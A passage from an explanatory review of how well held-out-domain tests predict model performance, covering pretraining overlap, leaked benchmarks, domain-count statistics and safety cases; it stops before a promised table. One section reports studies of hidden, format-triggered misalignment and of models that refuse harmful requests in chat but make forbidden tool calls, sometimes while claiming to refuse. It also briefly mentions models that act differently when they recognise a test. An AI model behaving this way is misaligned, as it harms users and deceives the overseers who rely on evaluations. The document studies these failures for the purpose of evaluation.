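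When Yu and colleagues applied both changes to ten training methods, the ranking shifted. With ResNet-50, Fishr fell from third to eighth and RSC rose from seventh to second, although SWAD, which averages a network's weights over part of its training, stayed first. Some of this is probably noise, since the seven lowest methods were within 1.4 points of each other. But the rankings with self-supervised pretraining were also closer to the rankings without pretraining (a rank correlation of about 0.6, compared with 0.26 for the usual pretraining). Self-supervised pretraining still uses ImageNet's photographs, so it reduces the overlap but doesn't remove it.

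### DomainBed split by what CLIP already knew

Newer methods start from CLIP and score much higher on DomainBed. In *Is Large-Scale Pretraining the Secret to Good Domain Generalization?*, Teterwak, Saito and colleagues (2024) asked whether the gains came from better methods or only from better pretraining. They found exact copies of some test images in LAION. They then divided the images in five DomainBed datasets by how well CLIP had learned them before fine-tuning.

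CLIP turns both images and captions into lists of numbers, called embeddings. For each test image, the researchers computed

alignment = cosine similarity between the embedding of the image and the embedding of "a photo of a [correct label]"

A high value means CLIP already associates the image with the right label. The researchers discarded images scoring below 0.15, many of which had wrong labels, and those above 0.4, which often had the label written in the picture. They counted the remaining images as covered by pretraining if they scored at least 0.21 and as uncovered otherwise. Then they fine-tuned CLIP with various methods, leaving out one domain at a time, and evaluated it on each group separately.

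| Training method | Covered images | Uncovered images |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 71.1% | 47.0% |
| MIRO, which keeps features close to CLIP's | 81.7% | 52.4% |
| CLIPood, the best single method | 84.7% | 57.1% |
| Training that includes the test domain | 91.0% | 75.8% |

The last row is a rough upper limit, because that model trained on other images from the test domain. CLIPood scored about 6 points below it on covered images and 19 points below it on uncovered ones. Most of both gaps comes from Terra Incognita, the wildlife dataset. On the other four datasets, CLIPood almost matched the upper limit on covered images (90.0% against 90.4%) but not on uncovered ones (66.4% against 74.0%). These averages are recalculated from the published figures.

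Teterwak and colleagues conclude that current methods largely fail to learn new general features from the training domains. The table doesn't quite support so strong a claim, since CLIPood also beat ordinary training by 10 points on uncovered images. The name "uncovered" may also mislead, because a low alignment score means that CLIP didn't link the image to its label, not necessarily that LAION has nothing like it. The image may be ambiguous, or its label may be wrong. When the researchers searched LAION for each test image's nearest match, the similarity between the two images predicted accuracy much less well than alignment did.

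### Pretraining without the sketches

Removing a domain from the pretraining data and retraining from scratch is a more direct test. Mayilvahanan and colleagues did this for renditions. They labelled 19,000 LAION images by hand, used some to train classifiers that separate photos from renditions, and kept the 57 million images most confidently classified as photos. They trained CLIP from scratch on these photos and on other sets of the same size.

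| Training images (57 million in each set) | Accuracy on photos | Accuracy on renditions |
|---|---|---|
| Photos only | 36.9% | 22.0% |
| 44 million photos, 13 million renditions | 37.3% | 40.5% |
| Random sample of LAION | 37.6% | 40.7% |

Replacing 13 million photos with renditions left accuracy on photos about the same but nearly doubled accuracy on renditions. Because the first two sets are the same size and come from the same collection, this is strong evidence that much of CLIP's ability with sketches and paintings comes from seeing many of them. Some ability to generalise remained, since 22% accuracy is far better than guessing among hundreds of categories. The drop in accuracy was fairly stable across training sets from 4 million to 57 million images, though commercial models use far more.

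Earlier work by some of the same researchers had removed from the training data only images very similar to those in the test sets, and CLIP still did well. Mayilvahanan and colleagues found that at least 6.4% of the remaining images were renditions.

### New dates, familiar domains

Another way to get data that a model hasn't seen is to collect it after the model's release. In *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) compared 13 methods for forecasting time series, such as temperature or electricity use, on data from January 2026 onwards. Six of the methods were pretrained models, all of them public by then, so none could have memorised the answers.

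The pretrained models still did best on visits to Wikipedia pages, where the best of them had errors 17 to 28% lower than the best classical method's. The best of them also had errors about 13% lower on weather and air quality, but on Danish electricity data their errors were about 11% higher. On exchange rates, no method was reliably better than any other.

Wikipedia page views also make up most of the pretraining data for TimesFM, one of the model families in the study. To check whether Wikipedia data are easier for all pretrained models, Moghadasi and Ghaderi ranked the six models against each other on every series. The TimesFM models ranked an average of 0.53 places higher than the Chronos models on Wikipedia, but only 0.09 places higher on everything else. Both families forecast the same series, so the difficulty of the series can't explain the larger gap on Wikipedia.

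Moghadasi and Ghaderi call the effect modest and present it as an association. TimesFM's design might happen to suit page views, which have sudden spikes, and the study includes only one model family with a well-described source. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a later date as a substitute for a new domain. New scans from a hospital in the pretraining data may all be of patients the model has not seen, but they come from the same scanners and staff.

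Using test data from later dates also helps prevent a different problem, in which a model has already seen the test data during pretraining. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) describes a benchmark whose creators unknowingly included three datasets that developers had used to pretrain some of the tested models. Those models had clearly lower errors on the three datasets than the other models did.

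### Leaked tests in language models

A language model's pretraining data may contain the test questions and their answers. Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026) checked four public base models for this in *Benchleaking Is Accelerating*. Base models have been pretrained but haven't had the later training that turns them into assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples and one test question, then let it keep writing after its answer. Some models then wrote other questions from the same test, with the correct answers, though none of these were in the prompt.

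The researchers counted a test item as leaked only if the model reproduced the complete question, any options and the reference answer. They then recalculated each model's average score on 20 benchmarks, marking every leaked item wrong. The table includes leak rates for HumanEval (programming problems) and GSM8K (school mathematics problems).

| Base model | HumanEval leaked | GSM8K leaked | Average score | Score without leaked items |
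|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 80.1% | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 4.4% | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 5.1% | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.8% | 78.0 | 76.5 |

ERNIE fell from first place to last in the recalculated scores. It had copied a spelling mistake from one of the HumanEval problems, which is hard to explain unless it had seen the test. The recalculated scores are probably too low, because a model might have solved some leaked problems anyway. WinoGrande also produced false matches. It consists of pairs of nearly identical sentences, so a model that is given one can write the other, and all four models appeared to leak 13 to 14% of it.

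Training data can also contain the same problem as a test item in different words. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, searched for such equivalents in the public training data of the language model Olmo 3. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short programming tasks, and for 76% of the problems from the programming contest site CodeForces.

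To measure the effect, they fine-tuned Olmo 3 on reworded versions of half the questions in MuSR, a reasoning benchmark. Accuracy rose by about 20 points on both that half and the half they had left out. It stayed flat on a related benchmark, but that benchmark was so hard for Olmo 3 that an improvement might not have shown. Holding out only some of a benchmark's questions therefore wouldn't have revealed the problem, but holding out the whole benchmark might have. This is another reason to leave out whole domains, if the developer can keep them out of every stage of training.

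### When overlap doesn't spoil the forecast

Someone who uses an app to identify drawings doesn't care whether sketches were new to it. If the app learned about sketches from the web, and users' sketches look like those on the web, it will probably do about as well on them as it did in the test. The test would then still predict performance after deployment, even though overlap with pretraining would undermine the claim that the model can handle unfamiliar domains. Yu and colleagues accept part of this argument, writing that people who simply want good test performance should use the strongest pretraining available.

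The argument works if pretraining covers future domains about as well as it covers the held-out ones. In Geras and Sutton's terms, coverage varies across the population of domains, and the held-out domains must be typical in their coverage too.

For example, suppose a developer fine-tunes a pretrained model on four public X-ray collections, holding out each in turn to estimate the model's accuracy, and then sells it to a hospital that has never put its scans online. The pretraining data may include all four collections but nothing from the hospital, so the estimate could be much too high. If the four collections were also private, the estimate would be more realistic, even with the same pretraining.

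CLIPood's results give an idea of how large the error could be. If 80% of the test images are covered, the expected accuracy is 0.8 × 84.7 + 0.2 × 57.1 = 79.2%. If only 20% of deployment images are covered, with the same accuracy on each group, it falls by about 17 points to 0.2 × 84.7 + 0.8 × 57.1 = 62.6%.

Errors in this direction are probably more common than the reverse, because benchmarks usually consist of public data, which Moghadasi and Ghaderi point out is also the kind that ends up in pretraining. Replaying recent conversations avoids much of this problem, since pretraining probably covers last month's conversations about as well as next month's.

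The argument doesn't apply to leaked test items. Memorising the solution to a HumanEval problem rarely helps a model solve a programmer's different problem, so the score overstates how well the model will do in use as well as in new domains. Overlap can also distort comparisons between models. If one model was trained on the test domain and another wasn't, their ranking may reverse in a domain that is new to both.

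### What would settle it for a particular model

To find out whether a held-out domain was new to a particular model, a developer or auditor would need a list of the data sources for every stage of training, with dates, and a way to search the data. Test material can also enter after pretraining. For example, Spiesberger and colleagues found exact copies of at least 49.5% of a logic benchmark in the data for Olmo 3's reinforcement learning. Olmo's developers have since fixed this.

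The search should look for three things:

1. Copies of the test items. Matching text is enough to find most of these.
2. Items that pose the same problem in other words. None of the standard filters that Spiesberger and colleagues tried removed more than 6.5% of the equivalents they had found. They instead compared items by meaning and had a language model check the closest matches. It was important to look beyond the best match, which was an equivalent for only 28% of CodeForces problems, compared with 76% when they checked the top 100 in each training dataset.
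3. Other examples from the same domain. Mayilvahanan and colleagues' classifier for photos and renditions is a model for this. It requires a clear definition of the domain and some labelled examples.

A company that trains large models has the computing resources to do this. Spiesberger and colleagues processed 260 gigabytes of text in about two days on eight graphics processors, although that text included only 1% of Olmo 3's pretraining data.

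A search can show that a domain was in the training data, but not how much it raised the score. Retraining without the domain would measure that, but few developers could justify the expense for a large model. In *Domain Generalization in-the-Wild*, Son, Zhao and colleagues (2025) approximated this by training CLIP to forget the styles in DomainNet. Its accuracy on sketches fell from 57.9% to 45.5%, but its average accuracy on 33 other datasets also fell, from 51.1% to 45.5%, so the procedure removed more than the intended domains. A developer could also compare scores on held-out domains found in the training data with scores on those not found there, after adjusting for difficulty.

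Outsiders usually can't check whether a commercial model's training data overlap with the held-out domain, because, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) notes, vendors often don't reveal where the data come from. They can only look for signs of overlap in the model's behaviour, which are hard to interpret. *Measuring Pretraining Contamination in Public Medical Vision-Language Benchmarks* (2026) tested four models on three medical benchmarks by checking whether each model assigned a higher probability to the questions in their published order than in other orders. Two of the 12 combinations looked suspicious, but one of those results came from how the benchmark groups its questions. Finding no signs of overlap doesn't rule it out either, because, as Qin and colleagues point out, a model that reproduces no test items may still have trained on them.

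## How many domains are needed, and how like the future they must be

Even if every held-out domain was new to the model, a developer may have only four of them. How well four domains support a forecast for a fifth depends partly on simple arithmetic and partly on whether the fifth resembles the others, which is much harder to establish.

### Domains are the sample size

Suppose a finished model is right for 80% of patients on average, but its accuracy varies between hospitals with a standard deviation of 5 points. A developer tests it on m patients at each of n hospitals. The variance of the average accuracy has two parts:

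variance ≈ (variance between hospitals) / n + (variance between patients) / (n × m)

In squared percentage points, the variance between hospitals is 25 and the variance between patients is about 1,600 (80 × 20). With four hospitals and 1,000 patients at each, the variance of the average is 25/4 + 1,600/4,000 = 6.65, which gives a standard error of 2.6 points. Testing 100,000 patients at each hospital would reduce the standard error only to 2.5 points. Spreading the same 4,000 patients over eight hospitals would reduce it to 1.9.

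The average over the 4,000 patients from four hospitals is about as precise as an average over 240 patients drawn one at a time from all hospitals. Adding more patients from the same four hospitals cannot raise the 240 above about 260.

Dwork, Hu and Shao (2025), in *How Many Domains Suffice for Domain Generalization?*, study how many domains a developer needs for training. Their goal is a model whose error stays below a threshold τ in nearly all domains, and they assume that some available model stays below a slightly stricter threshold, τ − α, in all of them. The number of domains needed depends on what they call the domain shattering dimension, the size of the largest set of domains in which every pattern of success and failure is possible. Three hospitals, for example, have eight such patterns. If each pattern has an available model that fits it, with error below τ − α where the model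 succeeds and above τ where it fails, then knowing that a model succeeds at two of the hospitals doesn't help predict whether it will succeed at the third.

Dwork and colleagues prove that the number of domains needed grows in proportion to this dimension, up to logarithmic factors, so no fixed number is enough for every problem. If all the domains are very similar, the dimension is 1, however complex the models are. A hospital developer can't use the theorem to work out how many domains they need, because calculating the dimension would require knowing how every available model performs in every possible domain.

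### Three calculations for the next domain

The first calculation assumes only that the n old domains and the next one are interchangeable, as in Geras and Sutton's argument that the held-out-domain score is unbiased. Each of the n + 1 domains is then equally likely to have the lowest score, so the next one scores below all the others with probability 1/(n + 1), or 20% with four old domains. This is approximate because the deployed model trains on one more domain than the models behind the old scores. The calculation also ignores ties and doesn't show how much lower the next score might be.

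The second calculation applies when the developer has set a pass mark in advance, such as an AUC of 0.75, and every domain has passed. If a share p of all domains would fail, the chance of seeing no failures in n independent domains is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 0.05 and solving for p gives the 95% upper limit:

upper limit = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

| Domains | Chance that the next scores lowest | Upper limit on the share that fail, after no failures |
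|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20% | 53% |
| 10 | 9% | 26% |
| 19 | 5% | 15% |
| 59 | 1.7% | 5% |

Four passes out of four are compatible with a model that fails in half of all domains. With ten domains, a single failure raises the upper limit on the failure rate from 26% to 39%. The calculation treats the n models as the deployed model and assumes that each domain has enough test data to show whether the model passed. It also assumes that the domains are independent draws from the population, which is often the weakest assumption.

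In *Predictive Inference in Multi-environment Scenarios* (2024), Duchi, Gupta and colleagues turn the first calculation into a guarantee about individual predictions. Suppose a developer has data from 19 hospitals and wants to predict how many days each patient will stay.

1. Leave out each hospital in turn, train on the other 18, and find the error that about 90% of predictions at the left-out hospital stay within.
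2. Take the largest of these 19 errors, say four days.
3. For a new patient, collect the predictions of all 19 models. If they run from six to seven days, the interval is two to eleven days.

If the hospitals are interchangeable, intervals built with Duchi and colleagues' rule have at least a 95% chance of being right for at least 90% of patients at the next hospital. The rule implies that a 95% guarantee needs at least 19 hospitals, since 1/(19 + 1) is 5%. With fewer, it gives no finite interval. Duchi and colleagues found in experiments that the intervals can be wider than necessary, and they suggest narrowing them with a small amount of data from the new hospital.

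The third calculation gives a range for the next score. When Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz tested ordinary training on PACS, accuracy was 88.1% on art, 78.0% on cartoons, 97.8% on photos and 79.1% on sketches. The mean is 85.8% and the standard deviation is 9.2 points. If a fifth style comes from the same bell curve, its 95% prediction interval is

85.8 ± 3.18 × 9.2 × √(1 + 1/4) = 85.8 ± 32.8

or from 53% to an impossible 119%. The multiplier is 3.18 instead of the familiar 1.96 because four scores give only a rough estimate of the standard deviation. The same calculation for VLCS and Office-Home gives intervals from about 26% to above 100%.

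The interval's upper end is above 100%, so the bell curve is a poor fit. On the probit scale that Miller and colleagues use for accuracies, the PACS interval runs from about 20% to 99.9%. Four scores are too few to tell which scale is right, so the lower end depends mostly on an assumption. The four styles also weren't a random sample of styles, and any two of the models shared most of their training data.

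Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz give the PACS average a standard error of 0.5 points. They calculated it from three repeats of the study on the same four styles, so it measures only how much the average would change in another repeat. As an estimate for all possible styles, the average has a standard error of about 4.6 points (the standard deviation across the four styles, 9.2, divided by √4).

Using more domains makes the estimate of average performance much more precise but helps less in predicting performance on a single new domain. The table keeps the standard deviation from PACS and changes only the number of domains.

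| Domains | 95% margin for the average over all domains | 95% margin for the next domain |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | ±14.7 points | ±32.8 points |
| 10 | ±6.6 | ±21.9 |
| 30 | ±3.4 | ±19.2 |
| 100 | ±1.8 | ±18.4 |

The last column can't fall below about 18 points, because accuracy itself varies that much between domains. A developer who wants a narrower forecast has to build a model whose accuracy varies less, or find out in advance what makes a domain difficult.

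### Related domains count for less

Five hospitals owned by one company may share scanners, software and treatment rules. If the model does well at one, it will probably do well at the others, so the fifth adds little information. When the scores of any two domains have a correlation of r, n domains give as precise an average as a smaller number of independent ones:

effective number = n / (1 + (n − 1) × r)

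With ten hospitals and a correlation of 0.3 between them, the effective number of independent hospitals is 10 / 3.7 = 2.7. Adding more hospitals of the same kind can't raise it above 1 / 0.3 = 3.3.

Real domains usually form clusters. Three of the five sources in the ECG study are Chinese. If those three always passed or failed together, the five sources would count as three in the second calculation, and the upper limit after no failures would rise from 45% to 63%.

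Country isn't always a good guide to which domains are related, though. Leinonen and colleagues also trained a classifier to identify a recording's source from its diagnoses alone, and it had trouble telling apart some sources on different continents. It attributed American recordings to the largest Chinese source more often than to the American one, and it often mistook German recordings for ones from Shandong. Classifiers tend to guess the largest source, but that doesn't fully explain these errors, since Shandong was only the second largest.

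A cautious developer can treat each cluster as one domain and leave it out whole, as Fomin did with two collections of harmful requests.

### Overlapping training sets

The domains' scores depend on one another even if the domains are independent. With ten domains, any two rounds of validation share eight of their nine training domains, so one hospital with carelessly labeled data could lower the scores of the other nine.

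In the example from Afendras and Markatou, the model predicts the average of its training data, and the three sources are centred on −2, 0 and 2. The table shows the expected squared errors before and after the third source moves from 2 to 5.

| Source left out | Third source centred on 2 | Third source centred on 5 |
|---|---|---|
| First | 10.05 | 21.30 |
| Second | 1.05 | 3.30 |
| Third | 10.05 | 37.05 |

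All three errors change, even though the data from the first two sources stay the same. A developer who treats the three errors as independent measurements will usually calculate the wrong margin of error. The developer can't detect this mistake from the spread between the scores, because an effect that shifts every score equally leaves the spread unchanged.

*A Theory of Cross-Validation Variance* (O'Connell and Speiser, 2026) gives an exact formula for this dependence in ordinary cross-validation. Each observation affects the score directly in the round that tests it, and indirectly in the other rounds by helping to train the model. The paper separates the variance due to randomly dividing the data from the variance due to which observations are in the sample. A balanced design, which weights all observations equally in testing and in training, removes most of the variance due to random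 division. The variance due to the sample is the same for all methods that train on the same fraction of the data.

Their theory assumes independent observations from a single distribution, so it would apply to hospitals only if each hospital counted as one observation. Their confidence intervals also rely on large samples, and few developers have data from enough hospitals.

More encouragingly, Afendras and Markatou prove that, under mild conditions, the variance of their own estimate falls to zero as the number of patients grows, even with a fixed number of sources. But their estimate is for patients from those same sources, so adding more patients does not remove the variation between hospitals that matters for a patient at a new one.

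### Held-out domains that lie between the others

All of these calculations assume that the next domain is interchangeable with the old ones. But the domains in a dataset may be easier than those the model is used on later. On Rotated MNIST, for example, Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz got about 99% accuracy with ordinary training on each of the four middle rotations, from 15° to 60°. Accuracy was 95.6% on upright digits and 96.7% on digits turned by 75°, so errors were three to four times as common. A model tested on a middle rotation has been trained on rotations on either side of it, so it only has to interpolate. For a developer who expects digits turned by 90°, the two end scores are more informative than the average of all six.

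Interpolation is harder to recognise when domains don't lie along a line. In *Probing out-of-distribution generalization in machine learning for materials*, Li, Rubungo and colleagues (2024) tested models on three databases of crystals, the largest with about a million entries. The models predicted formation energy, the energy change when a compound forms from its elements. In more than 700 tests, the researchers left out every material with a particular element, crystal symmetry or similar feature.

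Most of these tests, in which a model makes predictions for, say, magnesium compounds after training on none, turned out to be easy. On one database, the best model had an R² above 0.95 for 85% of the elements left out, compared with its R² of 0.996 on a random split. Even a much simpler model based on decision trees exceeded 0.95 for 68% of them. The best model also exceeded 0.95 on every crystal symmetry group (space group) that the researchers left out.

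The models did well partly because most of them represent each element by properties such as its position in the periodic table and how strongly it attracts electrons. Magnesium has neighbours with similar properties, so most of its compounds resemble ones in the training data. Leaving out a crystal symmetry removes even less information, since a slight distortion can change a crystal's symmetry while barely changing its structure.

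Hydrogen, fluorine and oxygen were the main exceptions. To see why, Li and colleagues plotted the best model's internal description of each material on a two-dimensional map and measured how densely the training materials surrounded each test material. When they left out magnesium, 76% of its compounds lay in well-covered regions. When they left out oxygen, 87% of its compounds lay outside such regions. R² was close to zero for those compounds and above 0.9 for the few oxygen compounds inside.

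More training data from the familiar elements didn't help with these exceptions. On the largest database, increasing the training set from about 10,000 to a million materials made the average error on hydrogen compounds about five times as large.

The average result across the periodic table predicts performance reasonably well for another element like magnesium, but poorly for one like hydrogen. It would have been hard to tell in advance which elements were like hydrogen. Chlorine and sulphur also attract electrons strongly, but the best model performed well on them.

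An easy test can forecast performance well if the deployment is equally easy, as the work on distance-matched folds for maps showed. For example, someone screening new combinations of familiar elements may only need the model to interpolate. But success on even hundreds of such tests isn't evidence that the model can handle chemistry unlike any it has trained on.

### Types of domain that are missing altogether

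A dataset may also lack a whole type of domain in which the model will be used. Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) show in *Conditional misalignment* that such a gap can hide a lot of bad behaviour in language models. They studied emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on one narrow kind of bad behaviour starts to behave badly in unrelated situations. For instance, a model trained to write insecure code may also praise Nazis or give dangerous medical advice.

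The researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on mixtures of insecure code and ordinary helpful conversations. They asked the models eight open questions, such as how to make money quickly, and had a model judge the answers. When 20% of the training examples were insecure code, at most 0.4% of GPT-4o's answers and 2.1% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. Telling the models to format their answers as a Python string, which resembles the insecure training examples, raised the rates to 22.3% and 31.2%.

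A developer could hold out medical conversations, then financial ones, then travel advice, and find almost no misalignment in any of them, because none would include the code-like format that triggers it.

In another experiment, the researchers trained the models first on insecure code and then on ordinary conversations. After 10,000 conversations, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers to 0.41% of the code-formatted questions, about ten times the rate without the formatting. So later training can remove most of the misalignment, at least in this small and artificial case. Dubiński and colleagues cite MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), who found context-dependent misalignment in a model that had gone through safety training based on human feedback.

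Tool use is another type of domain that chat tests can miss. In *Behavior Beyond Text*, Gupta, Saha and colleagues (2026) wrote 384 harmful requests about finance, healthcare, education and law. They gave each request to five open models, first as an ordinary chat message and then with software tools available, such as one for making a wire transfer. They used fixed rules to decide whether a tool call was forbidden.

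| Model | Harmful requests refused in chat | Share of those that led to a forbidden tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-70B | 76.0% | 22.9% |
| Qwen3-14B | 75.3% | 51.9% |
| Command R 7B | 66.7% | 9.8% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 63.3% | 13.2% |
| Mistral-7B | 43.5% | 28.7% |

Llama and Qwen refused almost equally often in chat, but Qwen's refusals were more than twice as likely to give way to a forbidden call, so chat scores were a poor guide even to which of the two was safer with tools. Command R's low figure is less reassuring than it looks because, although the model rarely called a tool in response to a harmful request, every call it did make was forbidden.

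These models were fairly small, and the versions with tools named the tools explicitly, so the wording changed along with the setting. *Mind the GAP* (Cartagena and Teixeira, 2026) found a related gap in six frontier models, including GPT-5.2. The models sometimes refused in words while making the forbidden tool call.

Safety training in chat sometimes carries over to tool use. In a small experiment in *Before Retrieval Begins* (2026), researchers fine-tuned models on 80 harmful requests paired with written refusals, without any tool calls. In three cases, the models then made fewer harmful tool calls on new requests and still handled harmless ones normally. Another model, Llama-3.2-3B, also used tools less often for harmless requests. A developer can't know which result to expect without testing tool calls.

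More domains of the available types don't make up for a missing one. Suppose that 70% of a model's future settings are chat and 30% involve tools. The developer tests 59 independent chat domains and finds no failures, so at most 5% of chat settings fail, with 95% confidence. Without assumptions about tool use, the upper limit for all settings is

0.7 × 5% + 0.3 × 100% = 33.5%

Thousands more chat domains would lower this only to 30%. If failures with tools are common, testing in even a few tool settings would probably reveal them.

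### Checks that can rule similarity out

The easiest check is to list the features of the intended deployment, such as its countries, equipment, labelling rules, prompt formats and tools, and look for any that are missing from every available domain. This would have revealed the gap in both language-model examples if someone had thought to list the format.

A second check is to train a classifier to identify the source of each record. Leinonen and colleagues did this for the ECGs and recommend it as standard practice. High accuracy shows that patients from different hospitals aren't interchangeable, though the hospitals themselves could still be, since each might be recognisable in its own way.

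To test that assumption, a developer can measure how much each hospital's records differ from all the others' and see whether the new hospital is the most unusual. With four old hospitals, the new one would be the most unusual 20% of the time by chance. At least 19 old hospitals are needed for this result to be significant at the usual 5% level. With only a few domains, the check can rarely detect a difference, and that is also when the forecast depends most on the assumption.

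A developer can also order the domains by date or size and look for a trend in their scores. If four hospitals joined in successive years and each had a lower score than the one before, chance would produce that order only once in 24 times. The next hospital's score would probably be lower still.

The density map that Li and colleagues used for crystals can show, without labels, whether new cases lie outside the training data. It is only a rough guide to prediction error, because some materials in well-covered regions had large errors and some in sparse regions had small ones.

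None of these checks can prove that the next domain is similar. Most compare inputs, but the same input can have a different correct answer in a new domain, as when two hospitals diagnose the same recording differently. Labelling a few hundred cases at the new site would help detect this, but it directly measures performance only at that site, not at the one after it. Duchi and colleagues also show that an exact guarantee of the kind they give for a typical new environment is impossible for each particular environment.

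Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz call assumptions about how future domains relate to past ones untestable, and compare them to a scientific theory that has passed every test so far but could fail the next.

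## What weight a safety case should give a held-out-domain score

Anyone who relies on a held-out-domain score has to assume, to some degree, that the next domain will resemble the old ones, because nobody can prove it. In a safety case, developers state and defend such assumptions so that a regulator or customer can decide whether to accept them. Safety cases date from 1965, when Britain introduced them for its nuclear industry, according to *Clear, Compelling Arguments*.

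### From claim to evidence

*A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) divides a safety case into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim is a true-or-false statement about the system. Evidence is a test result, such as a held-out-domain score, or another trusted fact. An argument is the reasoning that links the evidence to the claim.

Suppose a developer leaves out each of ten hospitals in turn, and the AUC is above 0.75 at all ten. The developer wants to claim that the model is safe to use at other general hospitals in the same country. The argument needs at least four premises:

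1. The ten hospitals are typical of those that will use the model.
2. The product works at least as well as the ten models behind the scores, none of which is the product itself.
3. An AUC of 0.75 is high enough to keep patients safe, given how doctors will act on the results.
4. Patients, equipment and software won't change so much that the results no longer apply.

The developer has to support these premises with other evidence, such as a list of likely customers for the first and a study of doctors' decisions for the third. Even if all four hold, ten passes could come from a model that fails at about a quarter of such hospitals. To claim with 95% confidence that the model fails at no more than a tenth of them, the developer would need 29 passes and no failures.

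Developers often overlook the third premise. Hodge, Paterson and Habli (2025), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems*, warn against treating even 99% accuracy as a measure of safety. A system with that accuracy makes ten mistakes in every 1,000 decisions, and whether this is tolerable depends on what happens after each mistake.

Some safety cases give no argument linking their evidence to their claims. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* criticises a published example in which the claim that an AI system poses no risk of new kinds of cyberattack rests directly on evidence. A developer who supports the claim "safe for hospital use" with only an average AUC makes the same mistake.

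### More sites of a known kind

A held-out-domain score best supports the claim that a system will work at more sites like those in the test. This claim also depends on the assumption that the tested sites and the new ones are interchangeable. Developers can make that assumption much more plausible by choosing the test sites at random. If a country has 200 hospitals that might buy the model, and the developer tests it at 20 picked by lottery, the remaining 180 differ from those 20 only by chance. Few developers can do this, because they depend on hospitals that volunteer their data.

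The same score can deserve different weight for different models. Suppose a hospital requires an AUC of at least 0.75, and leave-source-out validation gives a forecast of 0.80. In the ECG study, the errors in such forecasts had a standard deviation of 0.026 for XGBoost and 0.137 for the ResNet. If the errors follow a bell curve centred on zero, the chance that the real AUC is below 0.75 is about 3% for XGBoost and 36% for the ResNet. These percentages are rough, because each standard deviation comes from only five forecast errors. Still, the difference is a reason for a safety case to include evidence of how accurate such forecasts have been, as well as the forecast itself.

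A claim about the average over many sites also needs less support than a claim about each site. A health ministry might accept a model that does well on average and withdraw it from sites where it does badly, but a single hospital can't offset its own bad result with good results elsewhere.

### New kinds of use

For new kinds of use, the developer also has to assume that whatever the model relied on before will still work. Leaving out more sites does little to support that assumption. Hodge and colleagues point out that a cleaning robot and a medicine-delivery robot meet different data even in the same hospital, because they do different jobs. A developer could leave out each of 50 hospitals in turn and get excellent scores for the cleaning robot, but would learn very little about how well the model would work in a delivery robot.

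The most direct evidence of how a model will behave in a new use is a test in that use, even a small one. For example, Llama and Qwen refused harmful requests about equally often in chat, and only tests with tools showed which was safer.

The safeguards around a model may also differ between uses. Anthropic runs filters meant to stop its Claude models from helping anyone build a biological weapon. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that the filters did not run on those contractor chats from May 2025 until April 2026. Even filters that work well on unfamiliar prompts can't block anything while they are off. A safety case therefore has to show that each use runs the same system the developer tested.

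### Attackers

A held-out-domain score can support a modest claim about people who reuse published attacks without studying the system. If a filter catches about 80% of the attacks in each public collection left out of its training, it may catch a similar share of the next such collection. To make this claim, the developer has to assume that attackers won't notice which attacks succeed and send more of those.

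The developer needs different evidence to claim that the system withstands adaptive attackers. Skilled people could try to break the finished system with at least as much access, time and money as a real attacker. The developer could also limit the number of attempts. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the developer suspends an account after five attempts, an attacker has about a 5% chance per account. An attacker who opens 20 accounts gets 100 attempts and a 63% chance, so the safety case would also need evidence that opening accounts is difficult.

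Models that can recognise tests call for a further premise, that the model behaves no worse when it believes a situation is real.

### Why a failure counts for more than a pass

A poor score usually counts more against a system than a good score counts for it, partly for mathematical reasons. Suppose a good model fails at 5% of hospitals and a bad one fails at 30%. A pass is 0.95/0.70 = 1.36 times as likely with the good model, while a failure is 0.30/0.05 = 6 times as likely with the bad one, so it takes about six passes to cancel one failure.

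Doubts about the test widen this difference. Suppose there is a 50% chance that the test hospitals are easy enough for even the bad model to pass at all of them.

| Result | If the hospitals are typical | With a 50% chance that they are too easy |
|---|---|---|
| Passes at all five hospitals | 4.6 times as likely with the good model | 1.5 times as likely with the good model |
| A failure at one hospital | 6 times as likely with the bad model | 6 times as likely with the bad model |

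The held-out hospitals may have been too easy. That makes the five passes much weaker evidence, since a model would pass an easy test anyway, but the failure is as informative as before.

However, the failure is weaker evidence against the model if something else could have caused it. If there is a 10% chance that a hospital's labels are so bad that every model would fail there, a failure is only 2.6 times as likely with the bad model as with the good one (0.37/0.145).

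Some failures have little to do with the claim in the safety case. Ordinary training scored 13% on DomainNet's quick drawings, which doesn't matter for an app that will only receive photographs. If a model fails at a left-out hospital, the final model may still do well there because its training data will include that hospital, but the failure is a warning about hospitals that aren't in the training data.

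Developers therefore have good reasons to investigate a failure before rejecting a system. But if they investigate only failures, they may discard the hospitals where bad labels made the model fail and keep those where bad labels helped it pass, which would make the remaining scores too high. They can avoid this by deciding before the test which problems would disqualify a hospital, then checking every hospital for them.

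### Uses that no test covers

Passes in the tested domains don't lower the risk in uses that no test covers. Suppose a developer starts out knowing nothing about the share p of domains where a model fails, and treats every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely (a uniform prior). The chance of n passes in a row is (1 − p)ⁿ, so after seeing n passes and no failures, the expected share is

∫ p(1 − p)ⁿ dp / ∫ (1 − p)ⁿ dp = 1 / (n + 2)

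where both integrals run from 0 to 1. With five passes, the expected share of failing domains is 1/7, or about 14%. This is much lower than the 95% upper limit of 45% for five domains, because it is an average over the possible shares.

Now suppose that a share u of all use lies outside the population that the developer tested, and that the system may fail in all of it. Then

expected share of use that fails = (1 − u) / (n + 2) + u

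The table shows the result when u is 10%.

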